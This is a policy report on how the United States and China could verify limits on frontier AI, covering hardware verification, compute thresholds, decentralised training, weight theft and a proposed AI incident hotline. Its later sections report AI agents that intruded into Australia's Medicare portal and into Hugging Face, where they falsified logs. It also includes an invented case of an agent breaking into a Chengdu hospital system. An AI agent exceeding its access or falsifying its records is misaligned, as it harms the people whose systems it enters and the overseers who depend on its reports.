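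The governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. China might suspect that an American-designed chip contained a backdoor, and the United States would have the same worry about chips from Huawei. Examining the complete structure of a finished advanced chip destroys it, so neither could rule out a backdoor by inspecting the chips it used. More secure chips might help, but they would take several years to replace enough of the old ones.

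In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Like tamper-proof location checks, these rely on adding a secure processor beside the AI chip and a protective case. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. The case might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

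FlexHEGs would extend verification to older chips with no security features, and the two governments could examine their processor more easily because it is simpler than an AI chip. Verification would still depend on the case resisting tampering, which Harack and colleagues warn is very difficult to ensure when a state is willing to spend significant time and money on breaking it. The processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work, which would give whoever controlled the rules power over another country's computing. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action.

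| Method | What the two sides must trust | What could leak | Cost | Readiness | Against a state adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices and a neutral data centre | The devices and the neutral centre's security | All files under test, if someone breaks in | Unknown at scale | A few years of serious work | Promising, but the neutral centre is unproven |
| Cankaya and colleagues' gateway | Physical guarding of the site, but no shared processor | Only hashes reach the inspectors | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration | Software simulation | Cannot stop secret work inside |
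| Confidential computing | The chip maker and the chip's secret key | Little, unless someone attacks the chip | Low on recent chips | On sale now | Weak if the state holds the chips |
| FlexHEGs | The added processor and its case | Little, while the case holds | A device for every chip or group of chips | Under two years to design and test | Depends on the case |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | Very little | About 1,000 times the work, for fine-tuning | Small models and single steps | Strong for declared work, useless for undeclared work |
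| Liu and Sharma's software | A disguised program on the operator's computer | Fingerprints of the run | Up to 19 per cent more time | Models of up to 2 billion weights | Weak |

The methods that look best against a state let both governments inspect simple equipment and then monitor it. Attestation by the chip alone is the most convenient for operators, but it requires the most trust in a device that one side made and the other side possesses.

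### Six layers instead of one

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, to avoid depending on any one of these methods. One uses the security features in AI chips. Another uses network taps, and they include FlexHEGs in this layer. A third combines re-running with sensors such as power meters. Trusted chips check that the declared work is reproducible, and the meters help show whether the data centre did any undeclared work. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

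Checking what a state's chips computed involves four questions. Did the operator produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims? Do those models meet the rules? Does the record account for all the work in known data centres? Are there any hidden data centres? Re-running a random sample of the computation answers only the first question, so a scheme that does this perfectly could still miss a forbidden run. A whistleblower might help with all four.

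In their view, a fully developed layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. Suppose three layers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If a single fault would disable two of them, the chance rises to 0.3², or 9 per cent. Such a shared fault could easily occur, because network taps and power sensors would probably both send their data to trusted computing clusters for analysis. A state that corrupted those clusters could defeat both layers.

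The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government might run a secret project with a few loyal employees who would never talk and could lie convincingly in an interview. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Judging by the 2025 and 2026 prototypes, that is still true. The software tests involved small models and opponents far weaker than a state, and the design that accounts for hostile states most thoroughly has only been simulated.

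Governments could improve this evidence fairly cheaply. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a demonstration with one server that runs a model, one gateway and one server that checks the results. American and Chinese engineers could build it together, load it with a model that neither country needs to protect, and invite both intelligence services to try to steal the weights or fake the record. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and deliberate attacks on proposed systems. Neither government would have to accept a limit on training before such a trial.

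## What would monitoring of chips fail to see?

Chip registers, satellite searches and checks on computation depend on dangerous models needing many chips in places that inspectors can find. Developers keep making this less true by getting more out of each chip and training across distant sites. Inspectors at data centres would also miss copied weights, research that needs only a few chips, and weapons that carry their own processors.

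### How fast a fixed threshold loses force

The computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. Scher and colleagues used a threefold gain each year, and several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

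The lowest recent figure comes from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the highest from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Two academic papers, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), give figures in between.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Data and model size held fixed |
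| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 2.2-fold | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Statistical model of test scores and training compute |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | Judgement based on the literature |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | The cheapest model to reach each level of capability |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out gains from better data, while MIRI's figure measures how little compute followers need to reach a level others have already reached. The data are also poor, since companies rarely publish how much compute they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that comparison implies a fivefold gain every month, or 5¹² (about 244 million-fold) in a year.

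If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *F* FLOP to train today will fit under a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after

log(F ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log(g) years

| Training run today | 2-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the trillion-weight example) | 6.9 years | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
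| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |

Hardware is also getting cheaper, with chip performance per dollar improving by 49 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Suppose the chips for a training run cost $100 million today. In three years, the chips for an equally capable model would cost about $1.1 million if efficiency also tripled each year, and about $30,000 if it rose tenfold each year.

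The parties could keep lowering the ceiling, but it would reach 10²² FLOP in two years if gains were tenfold a year, or in just over four if they were threefold. Lowering the ceiling would therefore work for a few years at most, unless something also slowed the gains.

A ceiling on the size of training runs might by itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, progress would slow when developers stopped scaling up. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to frontier models means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude or more. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, and developers could still use existing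 large models to produce training data for smaller ones.

A duty to declare large training runs would remain more effective than a cap on their size. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the newest models would stay well above a fixed reporting threshold. The threshold would miss later models that match their capabilities with less compute. That matters a good deal for preventing terrorism, but much less for a government that mainly wants warning of its rival's next advance.

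### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation splits a run among several clusters. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines over the internet. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down.

The decentralised kind is easier to measure because its developers publish their results. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the usual rule of thumb, that is

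6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

The run achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a central cluster of H100s. It was more than twice the draft treaty's threshold for approval and monitoring, but only about a fortieth of the treaty's ceiling. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion weights, also trained over the ordinary internet, that performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

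The risk from decentralized training depends on the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute had been growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could assemble enough hardware to catch up this decade. The largest network it found sustained 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 13 days and one of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 35 years.

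A state that wanted to cheat could connect its own small sites without needing volunteers, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical argument in the field and warns that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects ways governments could respond to distributed training that chip monitoring would miss. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, require owners to declare smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. The limits would affect many more ordinary computer owners, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

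A complete count of chips is a better response to split runs, because splitting a run increases the number of chips it needs. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that training across 10,000 nodes might take six times as much computation for the same result. A hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy about 79,000 chips for a year at one site, might then occupy 475,000, or more than 2 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Inspectors with a good register should notice that many missing. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 800 chips, so the extra chips needed for splitting it would do little to help inspectors notice it.

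### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers increasingly improve a model after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the successful ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI spent about as much compute on this stage as on the earlier text-prediction stage when it built Grok 4. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, so it can look much like serving customers to an inspector.

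A finished model can also do better if it reasons for longer before it answers. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference with roughly 25 times as much inference, although the paper's token counts for one science test (1.6 million against 111,300) give a ratio nearer 14. But in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain amount of reasoning, and models with more training did better at any given amount.

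Longer reasoning therefore weakens a training threshold without making it useless. A model just under the threshold may perform like one trained with ten times the compute, at least on some tasks, and negotiators could set the threshold lower to allow for that. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the current regimes with a training threshold, including the European Union's AI Act, places any duty on inference.

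Barnett points out that if dangerous performance takes a lot of inference, only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those, though they would still need to know what the chips were doing. Ord is more concerned about a developer that has a model reason at length, trains a new model on the results, and repeats the cycle. An agreement could count the computation used to generate those results as part of the training run. But a company that generates billions of answers for customers could save some of them for training, and a count of FLOP would not show which ones.

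### Stolen and released weights

Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of a few. If its weights leak, inspectors would have to find every small cluster that could run it, which is close to hopeless.

Deleting the model would not reassure anyone either, because a government that destroyed every copy would have no way to prove it. Developers make many copies during an ordinary training run, spread over thousands of chips and saved at regular intervals. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem and rates the public release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

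Ord adds that if a model performs well only with expensive inference, stealing its weights saves little for a thief who wants to run millions of copies. But the thief may need good answers to only a handful of questions, perhaps about a chemical or biological weapon, and would then be willing to pay for the inference.

The best response is to act before the weights exist or before they leave the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights inside, combined with close monitoring of the data centre. This could stop criminals but probably not a major intelligence service, and it does nothing about a developer who chooses to publish the weights.

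### Checking limits on research

Since better methods weaken a limit on compute, governments might try to restrict the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers how they could check compliance, but leaves open which research they should ban. It lists 28 mechanisms, though Scher warns that several may turn out to be undesirable.

At known AI companies, automated tools would read code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible breaches. Auditors might work at these companies full time, as resident inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies would register sensitive research plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. In declared data centres, inspectors would check the content of AI inference for forbidden research and review training code for methods that nobody had used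 before the agreement.

Reviewing training code would make secret research less useful. A group that discovered a better method on a few hidden chips would probably want to use it on a large cluster, where reviewers would see that it was unfamiliar. Code review would not prevent this if the group had a large hidden cluster of its own.

The need for experimental compute also helps inspectors, but only to a limited extent. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, so a small group could have made those discoveries without inspectors noticing. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones work at scale takes far more chips.

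People with the right skills are scarce. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number who matter, few enough for a government to notice if dozens of the best disappeared into a secret programme. If the research became a crime, Scher guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Suppose progress slowed in proportion, so that a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gain would become

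10^0.1 ≈ 1.26

or 26 per cent a year, and a thousandfold improvement would take 30 years instead of three. Scher calls the estimate of effort speculative, and the assumption of proportional slowing is no firmer. Still, the calculation shows why a long halt would depend so heavily on research limits.

Automated research could undo most of this. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but no longer needs the scarce experts who might expose it by changing jobs, attending conferences or confiding in friends. Governments can monitor AI systems far more intrusively than they could decently monitor people, but only on chips they know about. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for this reason.

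One proposal is to prevent such models from being built, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. AI agents already do so much engineering that this proposal comes late, but governments could still restrict more capable successors and keep existing models from spreading. Limits on research are also more open to abuse than chip counts, because a government could use the same powers to watch and silence scientists it disliked. Scher acknowledges this danger and is unsure how well the limits could be verified.

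### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. Both can reveal things that no sensor would, and governments could start using them immediately.

From SALT I in 1972 to New START, US arms treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia have allowed both sides to use national technical means, such as satellites, to monitor each other and have forbidden interference with them. These methods worked well for missile silos, but AI research has few physical signs apart from the chips, so intelligence agencies would rely more on intercepted messages, financial records and informants.

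Past cases suggest that informants do expose secret weapons programmes, but often years late. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described his country's illegal biological weapons programme, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. A defector also exposed Iraq's programme, after years of inspections. A similar delay would make the information useless against a three-month training run.

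The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also provides for challenge inspections, but no member has ever asked for one. Such a right may deter some cheating, but governments that are reluctant to accuse one another will not use it. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but few people would expose a state project in front of that state's officials.

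Whistleblowers need protection and a reason to come forward. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for AI, with asylum for informants and their families. Reporting fraud at a company is easier, however, because the law protects the informant. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a classified project could go to prison for espionage. An agreement would therefore have to oblige each state to make such reports legal, and engineers would have to trust that they wouldn't be prosecuted.

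Even a small chance that any one person will talk adds up in a large project. If each participant has a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 people talks is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With 50 people it is about 10 per cent. Automation would therefore weaken this method as well, by letting governments run secret projects with fewer people. Interviews and informants are worth having from the start of any agreement because they are cheap, but a government should not rely on them when deciding whether to accept a strict ceiling.

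### AI in weapons and human control

A drone that recognises targets by itself needs only a small processor, far below any threshold for a data centre. Two drones with identical hardware may carry different software, and an update can remove the need for an operator's approval. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. One reason is that an inspector who could read the software would learn how to defeat the weapon.

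CSET's idea of inspecting only the parts that control the use of force is the most promising reply. An inspector can confirm that the firing circuit on a sample drone accepts a signal only from a radio link to an operator, and has no connection to the targeting computer, without seeing the rest of the drone. But inspecting a sample on one day cannot show how the army will wire its other drones in a war, when jamming may cut the radio link and commanders will want weapons that work without it.

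Promises of human control over nuclear weapons or major military operations, such as those reported from Lima and Shenzhen, are even harder to check. They concern what happens in a command post over a few minutes, in a system that every government guards closely. In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service Perimeter, a system designed to let a small crew in a bunker order a nuclear launch if sensors detected an attack and the crew had lost contact with the leadership. The West knew little about Perimeter until the 1990s, and a change in software would be even easier to miss than that much machinery.

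Nobody, then, could fully verify such a promise, but governments could offer partial evidence, starting with doctrine. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is more useful than promising only that a human will decide, because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Officers train according to doctrine, and a rival's spies may notice if the training changes, although a secret order could still override the doctrine.

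Observing military exercises would show more than monitoring chips about how decisions are made. European states have long invited foreign officers to observe large manoeuvres, and these observers could be allowed to time decisions. If one officer approves 600 computer-generated targets in an hour, each gets six seconds on average, and the approval means very little. A slow and careful exercise would prove less, since the host may have staged it.

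A system's design gives the firmest evidence when the promise is about design. A government could use a spare launch console to show that an order needs two physical keys and that no computer can turn them, but it could not show that the people holding the keys would question the information on their screens. Inspectors could therefore partly check a promise that "no AI system can transmit a launch order," but they would mostly have to trust a promise that "humans will be involved in major military decisions."

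Sealed records could help after a disputed strike. A weapon or command system could log each approval and send a hash of the log to a neutral body, using the same procedure that researchers propose for training runs. The state could later open the log to show that an officer had approved the strike and how long the officer took. It would probably do so only when the log supported its case, but the other side could still learn something from a refusal.

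## What would threat reduction mean for frontier AI?

Stolen model weights, runaway AI agents and secret laboratories too small for chip monitoring to detect would endanger both the United States and China. The two governments could work together to reduce these dangers without first opening their data centres to inspectors. Washington has done similar work with Moscow and, on a smaller scale, with Beijing.

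### Paying to destroy Soviet missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new countries that could barely afford to guard them. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to pay for securing and destroying the weapons. Their programme cost more than $10 billion over 25 years. With its help, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus had all given up nuclear weapons by November 1996, according to DTRA's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, an account by the Pentagon agency that ran it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the results up to 31 May 2013:

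| | Completed | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |

Russia left before the programme had met most of these targets. In October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the underlying agreement, which expired the following June. American funding was still available, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* puts the Obama administration's request for the Pentagon programme at $519.1 million for the 2013 fiscal year. Some work on nuclear materials continued under a narrower arrangement, but Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after seizing Crimea.

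American officials had always checked how Russia spent the money. In the 1990s Russia needed help badly enough to let them onto its bases, although it did not let them watch it dismantle warheads. By 2012 it could pay for the work itself and had less reason to accept the visits. The programme continued elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes how it had grown from an emergency response to the Soviet collapse into a wider effort to keep such weapons from terrorists and hostile states.

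Very little of this transfers directly to AI. Unlike a destroyed missile, a deleted model can survive in copies, and a government cannot prove that none remain. China also doesn't need American money, so neither country could buy access to the other's laboratories. The choice of problem is still a useful precedent. Washington and Moscow both feared that a third party would steal a warhead, and they could reduce that risk while still aiming missiles at each other.

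The United States and China tried something similar when they jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that tries to keep the experts talking. NTI helped organise an unofficial meeting at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, where specialists discussed subjects including the use of AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites. The building and the professional contacts have outlasted the official programme, which would make the programme easier to restart.

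### Rules at sea and unanswered calls

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and avoid mock attacks on its ships. It put no limit on either fleet. Officers from both navies met regularly to go over recent incidents, mostly out of public view. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

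*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) notes that an American national commission on AI proposed a version of the agreement for autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, has held up the original as a model. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, instead base their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. In their version for AI, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for notification and review incidents. They think such talks survive when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. The record of the maritime meetings only partly supports this. China cancelled them in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives,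 and they resumed in 2024.

Washington and Moscow also set up nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, which are staffed day and night and send short, formatted messages, such as notice of a missile launch or the movement of a bomber. Most of the messages are routine, which keeps the staff in practice and makes an unusual one easier to notice. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the centres as a useful model with one serious flaw. They were built for governments reporting on their own weapons, but a government may not know about an AI incident until a company chooses to report it.

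The crisis lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The United States and China set up a hotline in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Kimmel recounts that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried the defence link and the Chinese army did not connect the call. Even in normal times, a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice.

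However, Ruhl mentions reports that General Mark Milley used the defence link in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. He adds that successful calls usually stay secret, so the public record may understate how useful the link has been. Still, Beijing has used silence to show displeasure, and new equipment would not change that. Moving the AI channel away from the armed forces might help, as might giving it enough routine work that both sides would lose something by closing it.

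### Designing an AI incident channel

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the channel that the United States and China announced in September as a confidence-building measure, because it imposes no limits and includes no verification or enforcement. Its modest aims make it easier to agree on, but the two governments have not yet said how it would work.

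The channel has to begin inside each country, with a legal duty on companies to report. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need such a duty for serious incidents at the major companies. The time before a warning reaches the other country is roughly

time to notice + time for the company to report + time for officials to assess + time to send

A hotline shortens only the last of these. OpenAI had documented its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian government, and sending the email took seconds. Some existing laws also allow too much time for reporting. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state government, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

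Al-Sayed considers a channel pointless unless the state also regulates the companies. Karson and Koh agree that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway, because building it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Opening the channel first is better, because a victim often notices an intrusion before the company responsible does. A channel that let the victim's government ask "is this yours?" would be useful immediately, though far more useful once the other government could compel a company to answer.

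The second requirement is a shared threshold. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. Triolo would set the bar lower, at an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Separate levels could accommodate both, and Karson and Koh do propose three tiers for the channel. One possible scale, with deadlines chosen only for illustration, is:

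| Level | Test | Deadline for first message | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | An agent entered a foreign system without causing serious harm | Monthly summary | Technical staff |
| Urgent | Danger to life or heavy economic loss | Two hours after the government learns of it | Duty officers and foreign ministries |
| Extreme | Possible effect on nuclear command or similarly vital systems | At once | The leaders' offices as well |

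The routine level matters because it would keep the line in use. The top level follows a suggestion by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who told VOA that such incidents should quickly reach both leaders.

Each end of the telephone line needs someone competent on duty at all hours. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, and that the foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people if each spends 35 hours a week on duty. Having an engineer and an interpreter on every shift would take about ten people in each country, a trivial cost for either government. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva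 talks partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the same mismatch could occur on the telephone line.

Proposals differ on whether to involve the armed forces. Karson and Koh want civilian hosts because military contacts are the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Both could be right, since a runaway commercial agent and a malfunctioning naval drone need different people to explain them. If it is not yet clear whether an incident is civilian or military, the civilian staff could send the first message and copy it to the military line.

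A standard form would save time and prevent mistakes in translation. It might list the systems affected, the harm so far, whether the agent is still running, what the sender has done to stop it and what the sender does not yet know. Negotiators could adapt existing categories. Karson and Koh point to a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the public AI Incident Database and CSET's classification of AI harms.

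The recipient must also be sure who sent the message. AI can imitate an official's voice, so a telephone call alone is weak evidence of who is speaking, and a forged confession could start a crisis even if no incident had occurred. The 1963 hotline carried encrypted text between teleprinters, and each country delivered its code tapes through its embassy. The modern equivalent would be a digital signature. Officials would exchange the keys in person and use them on computers with no connection to the internet or to any AI agent. The signature would not show whether the message is true.

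That depends on follow-up questions. Each side could promise to acknowledge a message within minutes and answer urgent questions within a few hours. "We do not know yet" should be an acceptable reply, because an official who has to give a complete answer or none will probably wait or guess. A joint review some weeks later could deal with the remaining questions, much as the US and Soviet navies met to review incidents under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

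Finally, companies and governments will withhold information if they expect the other side to exploit it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The notice should leave out model weights, training methods and working instructions for an attack. Suppose the agent got in through an unknown flaw in common software. The victim needs to know which product to disconnect, but a full description of the flaw would let the victim's intelligence service attack everyone else who uses the software. The details should therefore go first to whoever can repair the product. The governments could also agree not to publish a notice or use it as evidence for sanctions. Each country's regulators should remain free to punish the company on evidence they gather themselves, or the channel would become a way to avoid accountability, which is one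 of Al-Sayed's fears.

### An invented incident

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that compares medicine prices around the world. One night the agent gets past a faulty login page at a hospital in Chengdu, and its repeated queries lock the pharmacy system. Doctors cannot see what their patients are taking, and the hospital sends ambulances elsewhere.

| Chengdu time (invented) | Event |
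|---|---|
| 02:10 | The pharmacy system locks and staff switch to paper |
| 03:00 | The hospital reports the failure to the Cyberspace Administration |
| 03:40 | The Chinese duty engineer traces the traffic to an American cloud company and sends an urgent query |
| 03:45 | The American duty officer checks the signature, acknowledges the query and calls the cloud company |
| 04:30 | The cloud company identifies its customer, which stops every copy of the agent and preserves its records |
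| 05:10 | Washington sends its first notice: the agent's owner, the time it stopped, and the fact that nobody yet knows why it broke in |
| 05:30 | Beijing asks whether the agent copied patient records, entered other hospitals or left anything running |
| 08:00 | Washington answers the last two questions and promises an answer on patient records by noon |
| Six weeks later | Engineers from both countries review the case |

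The victim's side starts the exchange, because at 03:40 the company has not noticed anything. Both sides also depend on records that the agent could not alter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so the American answers are much more reliable if they are based on records from the cloud company's network equipment than on the agent's own account.

Beijing still has to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. Suppose it initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the intrusion, and thinks a guilty government would deny responsibility nine times out of ten, while an innocent one always would. After a bare denial, the chance of a deliberate attack is

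(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 28 per cent

The denial alone barely lowers the chance that Washington is guilty. Suppose Washington also stops the agent within the hour and hands over records that Chinese engineers can compare with the hospital's own. If a guilty government would do this only one time in five, the chance that Washington is guilty falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8 per cent. The hospital and the probabilities are invented, but the example shows why the follow-up matters more than the first call.

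The case would be harder if an anonymous cloud customer had been running a downloaded open-weight model. The developer would have no record of what the agent did, and only the cloud company could identify the user. A duty to report should therefore cover cloud companies as well as developers. Even then, an agent running on someone's own computers might go unreported.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

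An incident channel deals with trouble after it starts, but some joint work could prevent it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that, before the September talks, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition. That is a sensible test for choosing joint projects, though many projects involve both.

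Protecting model weights is one of them. Neither government wants a criminal group to steal a frontier model, and Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors was about this danger. But each government also suspects the other of wanting to steal models, and the same defences work against both kinds of thief. One simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave a research cluster. At 10 megabits a second, copying the two-terabyte model from the opening example would take

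(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁷ bits a second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

which gives guards time to notice. American and Chinese engineers could publish general methods like this one without describing how any particular company protects itself. Visits to each other's laboratories, of the kind American officials once made to Russian bases, would show a rival's spies where to look.

Better security everywhere would make spying harder for both countries' intelligence services, and it would weaken the threat of sabotage on which some theories of AI deterrence rely. It would help less in China, where, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, developers publish the weights of almost all their models, which leaves thieves little to steal. The incident channel would be a good way to warn that a private model had been stolen. Cloud companies in both countries could then look for customers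 running the stolen model, although a thief who had altered the weights slightly would be harder to catch.

### Defending hospitals, banks and power grids

Countries could start to protect civilian infrastructure by limiting their own cyberattacks. The Straits Times describes a pair of proposals for this. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, and Jiang would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither proposal would strengthen a rival much, because each country could still attack on human orders, but for the same reason neither would stop a deliberate attack.

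Finding and fixing software flaws would do more for the hospital in Chengdu, but helping a rival do this is obviously risky. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would withhold the model from the public. It created Project Glasswing to help selected organisations repair their systems first. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. They accept that access might help Chinese defenders but think it is politically impossible for now. The refusal is easy to defend, because the model could also be used to find flaws to attack.

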